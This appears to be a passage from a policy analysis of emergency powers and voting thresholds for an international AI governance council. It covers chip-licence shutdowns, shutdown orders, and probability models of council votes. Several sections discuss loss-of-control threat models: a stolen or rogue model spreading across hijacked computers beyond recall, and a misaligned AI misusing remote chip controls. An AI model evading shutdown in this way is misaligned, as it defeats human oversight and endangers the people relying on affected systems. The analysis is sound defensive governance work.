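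Anyone drafting such a rule should notice that it changes what a refusal does. In an ordinary vote on a shutdown, a member that does nothing helps to keep the chips running. With licences, it helps to stop them. Suppose each member of the fifteen-state council holds one key:

| Signatures needed to renew a licence | Refusals that stop the chips |
|---|---|
| 15 | 1 |
| 10 | 6 |
| 6 | 10 |

If renewing the chips' licences requires signatures from two-thirds of a 15-member body, six states can shut down the world's licensed chips by withholding theirs. Requiring only six signatures for renewal would raise the number of states needed for a shutdown to ten, but anyone who stole or bought six signing keys could then issue licences too.

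A related design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), puts a processor that enforces rules inside a tamper-proof case with the AI chip. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could set the rules. In the treaty version in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the chips accept new rules only if all the participants, or a large fraction of them, sign. Refusing to sign keeps the existing rules in force, so a state could block an emergency restriction to protect its own company. The solution is to write the emergency procedure into the original rules, before anyone knows whom it will affect.

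None of this would help much if the invented case happened now. Petrie's design is for future generations of chips. In November 2025, MIRI's drafters knew of no significant recent progress on such mechanisms. They expected good ones to take another two to five years, plus time to make new chips or modify old ones. Early flexHEG devices might also have weaker security and support only simple rules.

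Speed would remain a problem even then. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken network connection doesn't disable chips by accident, but then refusing to renew them could also take days to shut chips down. To stop a stolen copy running on unidentified chips, the issuers would also have to refuse every owner who couldn't account for what their chips were doing. Sastry, Heim and colleagues warn in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that criminals, or even a misaligned AI system, could use remote controls of this kind to disable computing infrastructure. They think such controls may be justified only where the expected harm from AI is extremely high.

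### Ordering a shutdown

A usable shutdown order would name the model and its versions, list every known site, set one shutdown time for all of them, and specify who confirms that each copy has stopped. It should also specify what the company must preserve, because cutting the power erases a server's working memory, which may include evidence of what the model was doing.

The company running the AI is best placed to carry out a shutdown order, because it can stop every copy without shutting down anything else in the building. If it refuses, the cloud provider can turn off the servers, and if the provider also refuses, the state can cut the electricity. Scher and Thiergart point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that the site's backup power has to be cut too. Outsiders could check that the site is off by measuring its power use or with thermal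 imaging. A data centre can also unplug only its AI chips, which cameras or inspectors can confirm.

Barnett and colleagues consider shutting down a system relatively straightforward technically while it runs only in data centres. But Vox notes that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres, so shutting down one site would not stop them. Miotti's drills would help by measuring how long a withdrawal takes. A drill involving A, B and C would probably also expose problems that no treaty text could anticipate, such as an automatic system that restarts the model at another site.

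A company can reverse a shutdown by reloading the model's weights if they are still in storage. Deleting the weights would be irreversible and wouldn't remove stolen copies, so there is little reason to include deletion in an emergency power.

### The harm a shutdown does

A shutdown immediately cuts off the model's customers and other people who don't know they depend on it. A hospital might buy software that sends every request to the model in the background. Staff can return to older methods if they remember them and have enough people. Customers who switch to a competing model may overload it. In the invented case, some engineers repairing the hospital and power networks may be using the same model, so shutting it down could slow the recovery.

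Cutting the power to a whole data centre does wider harm, because the building often houses AI chips alongside ordinary computers that may run payment systems or store medical records. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend keeping the two apart, and the MIRI agreement calls for its members to try to do so. Until they are separated, an order to turn off particular chips is much better than an order to close the site.

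The council could compare its options with a rough calculation, illustrated here with made-up numbers. Suppose investigators are 80% sure that the hosted model drives the attacks, and that if it does, a shutdown would prevent half of the remaining harm. On average, the shutdown would then prevent 40% of that harm. If revoking the suspicious keys would prevent 25% by itself, the shutdown adds only 15 percentage points. It is worth ordering only if that additional benefit is larger than the harm to the model's other users. A council that weighed the harm to those users against the full 40% would order too many shutdowns.

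The ISIA draft requires states to limit harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which makes it easy for states to excuse such harm. A stronger clause would exempt verified essential users where the company can do this safely. It would also require hospitals and utilities to keep a tested fallback, which needs to be in place years before an emergency. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues more broadly that resilience should be a core element of national AI strategy.

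### Copies that nobody can recall

No order can recall model weights that people have already copied. The MIRI agreement aims only to prevent large modifications to models whose weights are public, because its drafters say it is not feasible to prevent people from using them.

Investigators might trace a stolen copy's internet address to a data centre, which could then disconnect the server. But Barnett and colleagues warn that a system could spread over personal computers or a network of hijacked machines, where tracking it down might be effectively impossible. They are unsure whether anyone could shut such a system down. The measures they list for further research include switching off parts of the electricity grid and using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics over a wide area.

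*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper (Vermeer, 2025), examines three extreme options: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI that would hunt the rogue system. According to a summary by Deep News, none was reliable, and the risks included catastrophic collateral damage and nuclear retaliation. An international council should not hold powers like these. Using them in response to a false alarm could do as much harm as a real incident, and few governments would sign a treaty that allowed them.

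It makes more sense to protect the targets. In the invented case, the countries under attack could disconnect hospital equipment from the internet, close the security holes the intruders used, and isolate damaged parts of the grid before the failure spreads. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* similarly recommends building resilience to incidents in which nobody can regain control. A council could help by sending every member the attackers' methods and addresses within hours. This would fall under "coordinating international response efforts", the vaguest item on Christoph's list. It would still work if a stolen copy were running in a country outside the treaty.

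## Why a two-thirds vote was proposed, and the rival rules

Once scientists have certified the facts and the council has a suitable order to consider, the members still have to agree. Under the Christoph plan, emergency measures pass with a "two-thirds majority of available Executive Council members" instead of the usual consensus. The full council then reviews the measures within seven days and may change them.

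### What the clause leaves open

Christoph gives one brief reason for the two-thirds vote: decisions in a crisis have to be swift. In an earlier chapter of the plan, Christoph blames the unanimity rule for paralyzing the League of Nations, and the vetoes of the five permanent members for deadlock in the UN Security Council.

These are reasons to take away the veto, but they don't explain why the plan requires two-thirds when a simple majority would be faster still. The two-thirds rule makes action easier than it would be under consensus but harder than under a simple majority, because an order from a fifteen-member council needs ten votes instead of eight. Christoph argues for dropping consensus but not for requiring more than a simple majority.

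It is also unclear how much the clause would change. The emergency section describes consensus as the usual requirement, but two other passages have the same council deciding by qualified majority (another term for a supermajority), and neither gives a percentage. If the ordinary threshold were already two-thirds, the clause would speed up very little, and if it were 60%, emergency action would be harder to approve than routine business. A separate provision lets the chair and two deputies approve emergency action, but how this relates to the two-thirds vote is also unclear. Anyone borrowing the clause should first settle the ordinary voting rule.

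The word "available" needs a definition. Because only available members are counted, a member that cannot be reached does not count as a "no", which helps if an attack has cut off a government's communications. But in the invented case, the unreachable members may be the ones whose hospitals are offline. The clause sets no quorum (the number of members who must take part for a vote to count), so if only nine of the fifteen could be reached, six votes would be enough. Drafters should also decide whether "available" includes a member that could attend but stays away, because its absence would then have the same effect as a vote against.

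Christoph's council would include leading AI nations, private-sector leaders and rotating members from other regions. Under consensus, an executive could block the shutdown of their own company's model. This is a better argument against consensus than the one in the plan. A two-thirds rule would give the executive only one vote among many, though a sound clause would bar the executive from voting at all when their company is involved.

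### The cost of deciding and the cost of being outvoted

The fuller case for a threshold somewhere between one half and unanimity comes from voting theory, above all from the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They imagine a person who has to choose a voting rule for a group of N members before knowing what the group will vote on. If k members must agree before the group can act, the person faces two costs:

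- E(k), the expected harm from decisions that the group takes against the person's will. It falls as k rises, and it reaches zero under unanimity, because the person can then refuse anything harmful.
- D(k), the time and effort of getting k members to agree. It rises with k, and it rises steeply near unanimity, because each remaining member can hold out for a concession.

The best rule is the k that minimizes E(k) + D(k). At that point, requiring one more vote would raise the cost of deciding by about as much as it lowered the cost of being outvoted. The chapter *The Rule of Unanimity* expresses the result as a fraction of the group, K/N. That fraction depends on the shapes of the two curves, which differ from one kind of decision to another, so the theory doesn't fix it at one half or two-thirds.

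The theory also shows why speed can't be the only reason for a two-thirds rule. If all that mattered were the time and effort of deciding, the most efficient rule would be dictatorship, as Buchanan and Tullock point out in *The Costs of Decision-Making*. The only reason a council votes, instead of letting one person decide, is that its members fear being on the losing side.

An emergency affects both curves. Each hour of argument does more harm while an attack is spreading, so D becomes steeper and the best threshold falls. This is Christoph's argument in Buchanan and Tullock's terms. But emergency orders are also more drastic than most ordinary decisions. A state outvoted on a shutdown may lose a service its hospitals use, which is worse than losing some money in a vote on next year's budget. E therefore becomes steeper too, which pushes the best threshold back up.

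Which effect is larger depends on the order. A demand for the company's logs does little harm to a member that opposed it, but a few hours' delay could do serious damage, so the threshold should be low. With a worldwide shutdown, both the harm to opposing members and the harm from delay are large. Christoph's clause applies the same two-thirds threshold to everything from a software patch to a global restriction on computing power, which is hard to defend on this theory.

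Buchanan and Tullock also compare collective decisions with private action before choosing a threshold. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a person gives a matter to the group only if the costs of collective decisions are lower than the harm from leaving it to private action. For each power in an AI treaty, the equivalent question is whether leaving it with national governments would do more harm than giving it to the council under the best available rule.

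Buchanan and Tullock's theory fits an AI council imperfectly because it assumes that whoever chooses the voting rule doesn't know which side of future votes they will be on. The United States and China already know which companies an emergency order is likely to affect, so founders will bargain for a rule that protects them. *Lit review of some international organisations* collects predictions from political scientists and legal scholars, including that similar states tend to accept weaker voting rules, and that organisations of only rich states do so more than mixed ones. A council with the United States, China and several developing countries would be very mixed, so its founders may insist on a higher threshold than would be best for the group.

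### The objection that a supermajority favours inaction

The political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg makes the main case against supermajorities in *Counting the Many* (2014). Under a two-thirds rule on a council of fifteen, nine votes for a proposal lose to six against. The rule gives extra weight to members who prefer the status quo, whatever their reasons. It protects any minority large enough to block, including a powerful one, though supporters often describe it as protection for vulnerable minorities. In the invented case, A, B and C could keep the model running with only three allies, no matter how many hospitals were offline elsewhere.

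The objection that a supermajority rule favours the status quo is stronger in an emergency than in ordinary lawmaking. If a parliament fails to amend a law, the old law continues, and people know how to live with it. But if a council fails to act on a spreading attack, the situation gets worse even though nothing has formally changed, so a rule that favours the status quo makes missed emergencies more likely.

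One reply is that false alarms can be worse. If members vote on their honest reading of the evidence, requiring more votes means requiring stronger evidence, which makes sense for an order that would put patients at risk. This reply is weaker if delegations vote to protect their own industries. Such votes are no guide to whether the order is justified, yet under a two-thirds rule six of them can block an order that nine members sincerely support.

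Schwartzberg, writing mainly about constitutions, prefers majority decisions with procedures that slow them down and make people think again. A better reply is that a council facing an attack can't wait a year between two votes, as a constitutional assembly can. Any protection against a hasty majority at the moment of decision therefore has to come from the number of votes required.

Her concern for political equality also carries less weight here, because it is about equality between citizens. Where each state has one vote, a country of one million people already counts as much as a country of one billion. If six states block a measure that nine support, the six might represent most of the people in the council's member states, or very few of them.

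Finally, drafters can choose what happens when a vote fails. If an order expires after a few days unless two-thirds vote to renew it, extending the order requires the same majority as starting it. This rule favours inaction at first and a return to normal later, which is roughly what a state worried about abuse would want, but it doesn't help a state whose hospitals are still offline because the first vote failed.

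### Evidence from thirty organisations

These arguments assume that giving up vetoes makes an international body more productive. Sommerer, Squatrito and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Decision-making in international organizations*, using a stratified random sample of 30 organisations, half global and half regional. They counted the decisions that each organisation's main body of member states adopted every year from 1980 to 2011.

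The European Union adopts hundreds of decisions a year and the International Whaling Commission about a dozen, so the researchers compared each organisation only with its own past. One index compared a year's output with that of the previous three years, and another compared it with that of all earlier years. The researchers then related both indices to "pooling", a score for how far members have given up their vetoes. Simple majority voting scores highest, followed by qualified majorities, with consensus and unanimity lowest. The analysis controlled for factors including the number of members, the size of the staff and how similarly the members vote at the UN.

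More majority voting was associated with more decisions in the long run. An increase in pooling from the lower quartile (0.12) to the upper quartile (0.37) was associated with a rise of 0.14 in the long-term index. The index uses logarithms, so this does not mean 14% more decisions. In the EU, a rise of 0.04 between 2010 and 2011, after the Lisbon Treaty had extended majority voting, corresponded to about 120 extra decisions.

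The short-term results are less encouraging for Christoph. The level of pooling had no clear effect on the short-term index, and the effect of a reform depended on how much pooling the organisation already had. Based on the regression coefficients, extending majority voting was followed by lower output unless the organisation's pooling score was already above about 0.36. The African Union, which already voted a good deal, saw a benefit after its 2004 reform. In the Arab Maghreb Union, where consensus dominated, the estimated effect of a 1991 reform was negative.

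Christoph's council would make a similar change from consensus to voting in the middle of a crisis. Sommerer and colleagues studied lasting reforms, not a switch lasting a few days, so their result is only weak evidence here. Still, delegates who have never outvoted one another may be slow to do so when hospitals are offline. Holding emergency votes in regular exercises would be an inexpensive precaution.

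They also found that giving outside groups, such as businesses and experts, more access to an organisation was associated with a fall of 0.17 in the long-term index where pooling was lowest and a rise of 0.24 where it was highest. A plausible reason is that under consensus any state can block what the outsiders contribute. If so, an AI council that gives companies seats for their expertise has another reason to decide by vote.

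This evidence measures how many decisions an organisation makes, but doesn't directly measure how quickly or how well it makes them. An organisation could look more productive by splitting each resolution into two. Politics can also affect the number of decisions more than the voting rule does. The UN Security Council adopted far more resolutions in the 1990s than before, under the same voting rules, because the great powers vetoed less after the Cold War.

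International organisations have not simply moved away from consensus. In *Decision-Making in International Organizations*, Gould (2016) coded the rules of 219 organisations and found a widespread and abrupt increase in consensus decision-making, which she interprets as a move towards greater opacity. Sommerer and colleagues, however, describe a long expansion of majority voting. The studies use different samples and measures, and an organisation can extend majority voting to some matters while adopting consensus for others. If Gould is right about opacity, a recorded vote has an advantage besides speed in an emergency, because the public can find out which governments refused to act.

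### The rules in the other proposals

Several other proposals for governing AI include voting rules. "Intelsat for AGI" is the philosopher William MacAskill's plan for a US-led coalition to develop AGI, set out in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). It is modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that states founded in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The proposed International Organization Controlling Compute Resources (IOCCR) would gather most of the world's advanced AI chips in a few monitored sites.

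| Proposal | Who votes | Ordinary decisions | Urgent decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christoph plan | Leading AI nations, company leaders, rotating members | Consensus or qualified majority, depending on the passage | Two-thirds of available members |
| MIRI agreement | United States and China at first | Consensus | Head of the technical body can change certain limits alone for 30 days |
| ISIA draft | Fifteen states, one vote each | Simple majority | Head of the secretariat can change certain limits alone for 30 days |
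| Intelsat for AGI | Countries, in proportion to investment | Simple majority; two-thirds for major decisions | No separate rule |
| IOCCR | Member states, alongside a strong executive | Stronger measures need more votes | About 30% of members can switch chips off |

*Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), a July paper from the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, sets no voting rule for emergencies or anything else, and instead keeps the scope of binding rules narrow. They would cover only loss of control and the biological, cyber or military misuse of AI. They would apply only to systems trained with roughly 10^26 to 10^27 operations that also show abilities well beyond the previous state of the art.

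His precedent is the regulation of banks after 2008, when governments agreed on common standards for the few banks whose failure would endanger the whole system and left the rest to national rules. In Buchanan and Tullock's terms, a narrow scope lowers the cost of being outvoted, so states might accept a lower voting threshold. Such a treaty would still need a rule for deciding how to respond when an attack happens.

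### Consensus between two powers

The MIRI agreement's two-member consensus looks like the slowest rule of all. The best argument for it is that an order accepted by both the United States and China has the support of the two governments that could do most to carry it out. If A in the invented case is the United States and its government refuses to act, the American copies will probably keep running even if fourteen other states vote for a shutdown.

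Consensus between two governments may also be quicker to reach than it sounds, since a two-thirds vote on a fifteen-member council means persuading ten. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* keeps the council small partly because the agreement is more responsive when fewer parties have to approve a change. This advantage would shrink if the council expanded, as the draft allows, but kept the consensus rule.

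Powerful states may also refuse to join without a veto. The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* summarises a study of founding treaties. The more unequal the founders were in power, the more likely the treaty was to include safeguards such as vetoes or exit clauses, and treaties tended to have one or the other rather than both. If a treaty had a two-thirds emergency vote and no veto, powerful states would therefore probably demand an easy way out, and a government about to lose a vote could threaten to leave.

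The effect of a consensus rule depends on what requires approval. Under the MIRI agreement, any training run above 10^22 operations needs written permission from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Either country can therefore block a new run, which favours caution, but either can also block the withdrawal of a model already in use. The head of the technical body can change the limits on the size of training runs, the size of chip clusters and the scope of banned research alone, but this would not withdraw a model from service. In the invented case, an American refusal would leave the council unable to act. The council could invite the countries under attack to join the discussion, but they would have no vote.

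### One state, one vote

The ISIA draft's strength, by contrast, is that no government can protect its own company alone. The council has five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected states, and no member has a veto. In the invented case, eight votes would carry an order if all fifteen members took part. Votes for and against acting count equally, so the rule gives equal weight to avoiding false alarms and avoiding missed emergencies.

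*Article III* of the draft also gives the council 24 hours to reach consensus on technical changes that the head of the secretariat proposes. If it fails, a majority of those present and voting decides. This is a sensible compromise, because members still have an incentive to find a text that everyone accepts, but a government can't block a change by stalling. Christoph's clause would be better with a similar deadline.

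The draft keeps a two-thirds requirement for appointing or dismissing the head of the secretariat, and a separate quorum of two-thirds of the council. The dismissal threshold gives some protection to an official who may have to impose an unpopular limit at short notice, because a bare majority can't remove them.

The rule's main weakness is that it makes some states less likely to join. The ten elected members could outvote all five permanent members, even if none of the ten had a significant AI industry. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* notes that majority voting makes decisions quick but raises the risk of exploitation, so states that expect to be in the minority are harder to recruit. The United States and China could both expect to be in that minority fairly often. If neither joined, even a fast vote would not stop a model running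 in their data centres.

### Votes in proportion to investment

MacAskill starts from the problem of getting the United States to join. It would hold 52% of the votes, and eight other founding members would share 15%. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Forethought defends this as politically realistic and quick. Major decisions, including deploying a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founding members. The US government could have built a satellite system without partners in the 1960s, but it accepted some loss of control in Intelsat for public relations reasons. It stayed out of the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining and did not offer weighted votes.

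This might work very well for an emergency that begins outside the United States, because one government could decide within the hour, and it would have the largest AI industry and half the project's data centres on its territory. Voting would not help if the emergency began inside the United States, since the other members together hold only 48%. MacAskill's answer is to give the leaders of all the founding members access to kill switches at the project's data centres, which are meant to prevent the United States from seizing the project. The plan does not specify whether one founding member could use a switch alone, which matters more in an emergency than the vote shares do.

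The plan's draft treaty text weakens the check on American power. It requires two-thirds of the votes for major decisions but drops the separate agreement of the founding members. Companies may also buy part of the remaining 23% of the equity, and their shares carry no votes. If companies bought all of it, and only voting shares counted, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 voting shares, or 67.5%, and could take even major decisions alone. A drafter who wants weighted votes should therefore fix each state's share of the votes and still require the founding members' separate agreement.

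Christoph also weights votes in the general assembly that sits above his council. Countries with advanced AI start with 100 votes each, a middle tier with 50 and the rest with 25, while companies and civil society groups share 200. Critical decisions need two-thirds of the total. To prevent domination, no member or coalition may exercise more than 40% of the votes. Taken literally, this cap would make two-thirds impossible to reach, because any winning side is a coalition. If the cap applies only to formal blocs, a bloc with 40% of the votes could still stop any critical decision, since that takes just over a third.

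### A minority that can switch chips off

The IOCCR plan departs furthest from Christoph's. The organisation would start with a strong executive modelled on the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU, so that it could act with little procedure. Member governments would check the executive, and a parliament could dismiss it. More severe measures against a state that broke the rules would need more votes. These measures would range from cutting off its access to the most advanced models to cutting off its general computing power.

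Some evidence counts against relying on a strong executive. Sommerer and colleagues found that organisations which delegated more to independent bodies produced fewer decisions. Moving from the lower to the upper quartile of delegation lowered the short-term index from 1.14 to 1.02. But they counted only decisions that the member states' main body adopted. Their figures would leave out an executive's own decision to switch off a dangerous system, so the finding is weak evidence about emergencies.

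The plan's most unusual feature is a collective off-switch for chips. About 30% of the members could use it, or five states on a fifteen-member council, though the plan leaves room for a higher threshold, possibly above one half. The low threshold is meant to stop a group of governments from shielding a dangerous project by declining to act, while still requiring more than one or two states to agree. It reverses the bias that Schwartzberg objects to, because five members could stop a system that six could keep running under Christoph's rule.

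Whether that is reasonable depends on what the chips are doing. If they are training a new model, a false alarm does little lasting harm, so a low threshold makes sense, particularly if people fear the next model might escape control. If the chips are serving hospitals in forty countries, five governments with a grievance could do serious harm. The plan's other principle, that stronger measures need more votes, suits the invented case better. Demanding the company's logs could require a third of the council, revoking the suspicious keys a simple majority, and shutting the model down two-thirds.

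## What each threshold does, worked with numbers

Simple arithmetic can narrow the choice between a bare majority, two-thirds and unanimity. These examples assume a council of fifteen members with one vote each (Christoph doesn't specify the size of his council). The probabilities and harms are also assumptions, chosen for illustration because nobody has data on how such a council would vote.

### Counting votes and absences

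Two-thirds of a full council is ten votes, so the blocking minority (the smallest number of members whose refusal defeats a proposal) is six. It would be eight under a simple majority of eight votes, four under a twelve-vote threshold, and one under unanimity.

Christoph counts only the available members, so the number of votes required falls with attendance. With twelve members present, eight votes are enough. With ten, seven are enough, which is less than half of the full council.

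Absences can still defeat an order even if absent members are left out of the count. Suppose eleven members favour an order and four oppose it, which is enough on a full council. If the attack cuts off five of the eleven, the vote becomes six to four and the order fails, because it needs seven votes when ten members are present. Requiring ten votes however many members attend would be worse, since with ten present a single refusal would block the order.

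A quorum prevents a small group from acting for everyone, but it also lets opponents block a vote by staying away. If the quorum is eleven, five members can block an order by staying away, while it takes six to defeat it openly. If the quorum is ten, it takes six either way. A sensible clause would set the quorum at ten and require at least eight votes to pass an order, so that no minority of the council could issue one.

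### The two errors

Suppose each member, deciding independently, votes yes with probability 0.8 in a real emergency and 0.3 in a false alarm. If n members vote and k votes carry the motion, the chance that it passes is

P(pass) = sum, for j from k to n, of C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j)

where p is the chance that one member votes yes, and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j members out of n. Each term is the chance of exactly j yes votes. In a real emergency, for example, the chance of exactly ten is 3,003 × 0.8^10 × 0.2^5, or 0.103. Adding the terms for eleven to fifteen votes gives 0.939, the chance that a motion needing ten votes passes.

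| Votes needed | Members who can block | Passes in a real emergency | Passes in a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 0.996 | 0.050 |
| 9 | 7 | 0.982 | 0.015 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.939 | 0.004 |
| 11 | 5 | 0.836 | 0.0007 |
| 12 | 4 | 0.648 | 0.0001 |
| 15 | 1 | 0.035 | below 0.0001 |

Raising the threshold from eight votes to ten cuts the share of false alarms that lead to a wrongful order from one in 20 to about one in 270. It also raises the share of real emergencies the council misses from about one in 240 to one in 16. Going from ten to twelve is not worth it, because wrongful orders are already rare at ten and the council would miss more than a third of real emergencies.

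Unanimity would miss 96% of justified orders. Consensus would miss fewer, because silence doesn't block an order. If half of the unconvinced members stayed silent, each member would object to a justified order with probability 0.1, and the order would pass with probability 0.9^15, or about 0.21, which is still very low for an emergency procedure.

Low attendance makes both errors more likely. With ten members present and seven votes needed, an order passes in 0.879 of real emergencies and 0.011 of false alarms, which is worse on both counts than requiring ten votes out of fifteen. *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* (List, 2004) explains why a fixed proportion is an unreliable standard of evidence by comparing a jury that votes 12–0 with one that votes 507–493. If jurors are equally accurate whether the defendant is guilty or innocent, the second verdict is more likely to be correct,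 because its lead is fourteen votes rather than twelve. A two-thirds vote can mean a lead of five (10–5), four (8–4) or three (6–3). List's exact result doesn't hold for members who are right 80% of the time in real emergencies and 70% in false alarms, but a two-thirds vote is still weaker evidence when fewer members vote.

Christoph's other emergency route, approval by the chair and at least two deputies, is weaker still by this measure. If there are only two deputies, all three people have to agree, which happens with probability 0.512 in a real emergency and 0.027 in a false alarm. The three could decide very quickly, and the full council would review their action within 48 hours, but their refusal would not be good evidence that there is no emergency.

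### Weighing a missed emergency against a false alarm

The better threshold depends on how often alarms are real and how much each error costs. Suppose one alarm in ten is real, and let r be the cost of a missed emergency divided by the cost of acting on a false alarm. The average cost per alarm, measured in false alarms, is then:

1. With eight votes: 0.1 × 0.0042 × r + 0.9 × 0.0500 = 0.00042r + 0.0450.
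2. With ten votes: 0.1 × 0.0611 × r + 0.9 × 0.0037 = 0.00611r + 0.0033.
3. The two are equal when 0.00569r = 0.0417, which gives r of about 7.3.

If a missed emergency is r times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is ten votes when r is between roughly 0.3 and 2.4, nine when r is between about 2.4 and 23, and eight when r is between about 23 and 210. Eight votes is better than ten once r exceeds about seven. The ranges are wide because one member switching from no to yes multiplies the odds that the emergency is real by (0.8/0.2) × (0.7/0.3), or 9.3.

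By the same arithmetic, a narrow majority may be weak evidence that an emergency is real. On average, twelve members vote yes in a real emergency and 4.5 in a false alarm, so an 8–7 vote in favor is more likely in a false alarm than in a real emergency. If one alarm in ten is real, the chance that this one is real is 4% after an 8–7 vote, 29% after 9–6, and 79% after 10–5.

The value of r depends on the order as well as the incident, because a shutdown does harm of its own and may prevent only part of the damage. Suppose an attack would do 20 more units of harm and a shutdown would prevent 40% of that, or 8 units. If the shutdown itself does 1 unit of harm, failing to order it in a real emergency leads to 8 − 1 = 7 more units of harm than ordering it, and ordering it in a false alarm does 1 unit. Then r is 7, and nine votes is the best rule. If hospitals depend on the model so heavily that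 the shutdown does 4 units of harm, r falls to (8 − 4)/4 = 1, and ten votes is best. At 8 units, the shutdown does as much harm as it prevents, so it isn't worth ordering even in a real emergency, whatever the voting rule.

Revoking only the suspicious keys might prevent 5 units of harm while causing 0.1. Then r is 49, and a simple majority of eight is best. This result supports a lower threshold for revoking keys than for a more harmful shutdown. It gives less support to letting a third of the council demand a company's logs. With these voters, a five-vote threshold would be best only if missing the logs in a real emergency did over 18,000 times as much harm as demanding them needlessly.

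A council that votes only after scientists have certified the facts would face fewer false alarms. If half the alarms that reached it were real, a threshold of eight votes would be better than one of ten as long as a missed emergency was at least about 0.8 times as harmful as a false alarm. Careful certification can therefore partly replace a high threshold, provided that members still judge the evidence for themselves.

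### The jury theorem and optimal committee rules

The model is based on a theorem, published by the French mathematician Condorcet in 1785, about groups that choose by majority vote between two options, one of them correct. If voters judge independently and each has the same probability, above one half, of being right, then a larger group is more likely to choose correctly, and its chance of doing so approaches certainty as it grows. With the figures used here, each member is right in 80% of real emergencies and 70% of false alarms, while a simple majority vote of fifteen members is right in 99.6% and 95%.

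Condorcet's theorem doesn't show that a simple majority is the best rule when one error costs more than the other. Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*, derive the best rule for a panel whose members may differ in skill. Each member's vote gets a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the member's chance of being right, and the rule then adjusts for the prior odds and the cost of each error. For n equally skilled members, the share of votes needed to act is

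½ × [1 + (ln(odds against an emergency) − ln r) / (n × ln(p/(1 − p)))]

Suppose a council has fifteen members, each right 75% of the time whether or not there is an emergency, and the odds are nine to one against an emergency. If the two errors are equally harmful, the formula gives a threshold of 57%, or 8.5 votes, so the council should require nine. If a missed emergency is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the adjustments for the odds and for the harm cancel, and a simple majority is best. Ten votes would be best only if a false alarm were at least three times as harmful as a missed emergency.

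That last result is quite different from the one for members who are right 80% and 70% of the time, where ten votes could be best even if a missed emergency did twice as much harm. A small change in assumptions about the voters can move the answer by a vote. This arithmetic cannot prove that two-thirds is correct, but it can rule out very high thresholds, such as twelve or fifteen votes, for any reasonable estimate of the harms. The best threshold also depends on the size of the council, as Nitzan and Paroush's *Are qualified majority rules special?* (1984) found. With 101 members who are right 75% of the time, and both kinds of error equally harmful, the formula gives 51%.

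The formula assumes that members are equally accurate in real emergencies and false alarms. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan (1997) solved the more general problem in *The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations*. Their solution accounts for each member's error rate in each situation, the prior odds and the costs.

*Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* (Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues, 2019) examines groups of animals or people who share the same goal. For a large group to avoid both acting on a false alarm and failing to act in a real emergency, the required share of yes votes must lie between the chance that a member votes yes in a false alarm and the chance that a member votes yes in a real emergency. In this example those chances are 30% and 80%, so both a simple majority and two-thirds qualify.

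But members who fear false alarms will already demand strong evidence before voting yes. Suppose each votes yes with probability 0.4 in a real emergency and only 0.05 in a false alarm. A ten-vote rule would then pass just 3% of justified orders, and an eight-vote rule 21%. A five-vote rule, close to the 30% threshold in the IOCCR plan, would pass 78% of justified orders and fewer than 0.1% of unjustified ones. When members already vote cautiously, a high threshold guards against false alarms a second time. Before setting the threshold, drafters should find out how readily delegations vote yes, which exercises could show.

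### When members do not decide independently

The model's least realistic assumption is that members vote independently, because governments have allies. Suppose one powerful state and five that follow it always vote no, perhaps because the company is based in the powerful state. Only nine members could then vote yes, so a ten-vote rule can never be met. An eight-vote rule needs at least eight of the nine, which happens in a real emergency with probability 9 × 0.8^8 × 0.2 + 0.8^9, or about 0.44. Barring the powerful state from voting would not make the two-thirds rule achievable, because two-thirds of the other fourteen members, rounded up, is still ten.

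A higher threshold protects better against a bloc that wants to abuse the council's powers. If six members always vote yes in a false alarm, the order passes with probability 0.80 under an eight-vote rule and 0.27 under a ten-vote rule. The choice of threshold therefore depends on whether drafters worry more about a bloc that shields a dangerous system or one that attacks a competitor's system.

Members can also make the same mistake without any alliance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, secret ballots do not make votes statistically independent, because voters share evidence and ways of thinking. Suppose that in one false alarm in ten the evidence is so misleading that each member votes yes with probability 0.8, as they would in a real emergency. Raising the threshold from eight votes to ten then reduces wrongful orders from about 14% of false alarms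 to 10%. Better evidence would help far more than the two extra votes, because without the misleading evidence wrongful orders would pass in only 5% of false alarms under the eight-vote rule and 0.4% under the ten-vote rule.

Common influences do not always invalidate the jury theorem. Estlund, in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, argues that the presence of an opinion leader does not easily settle whether votes are independent. Discussion makes members' evidence more alike but also gives each member more of it, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it usually improves accuracy. A council that skipped discussion to keep its votes independent would probably make worse decisions.

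The calculations assume that members vote the same way under every rule, but the rule may also change how they vote. Under an eight-vote rule, one member's vote decides the outcome only if the other fourteen split 7–7. A member who privately believes the emergency is real should notice that such a split points to a false alarm, with only a 4% chance of a real emergency even counting the member's own judgement, and might therefore vote no. Under a ten-vote rule, the vote is decisive only if the others split 9–5, and the same member would put the chance at 79%. Delegates in a crisis may not reason this way, but a threshold suited to the harm from each kind of error at least removes the incentive to vote against their own judgement.

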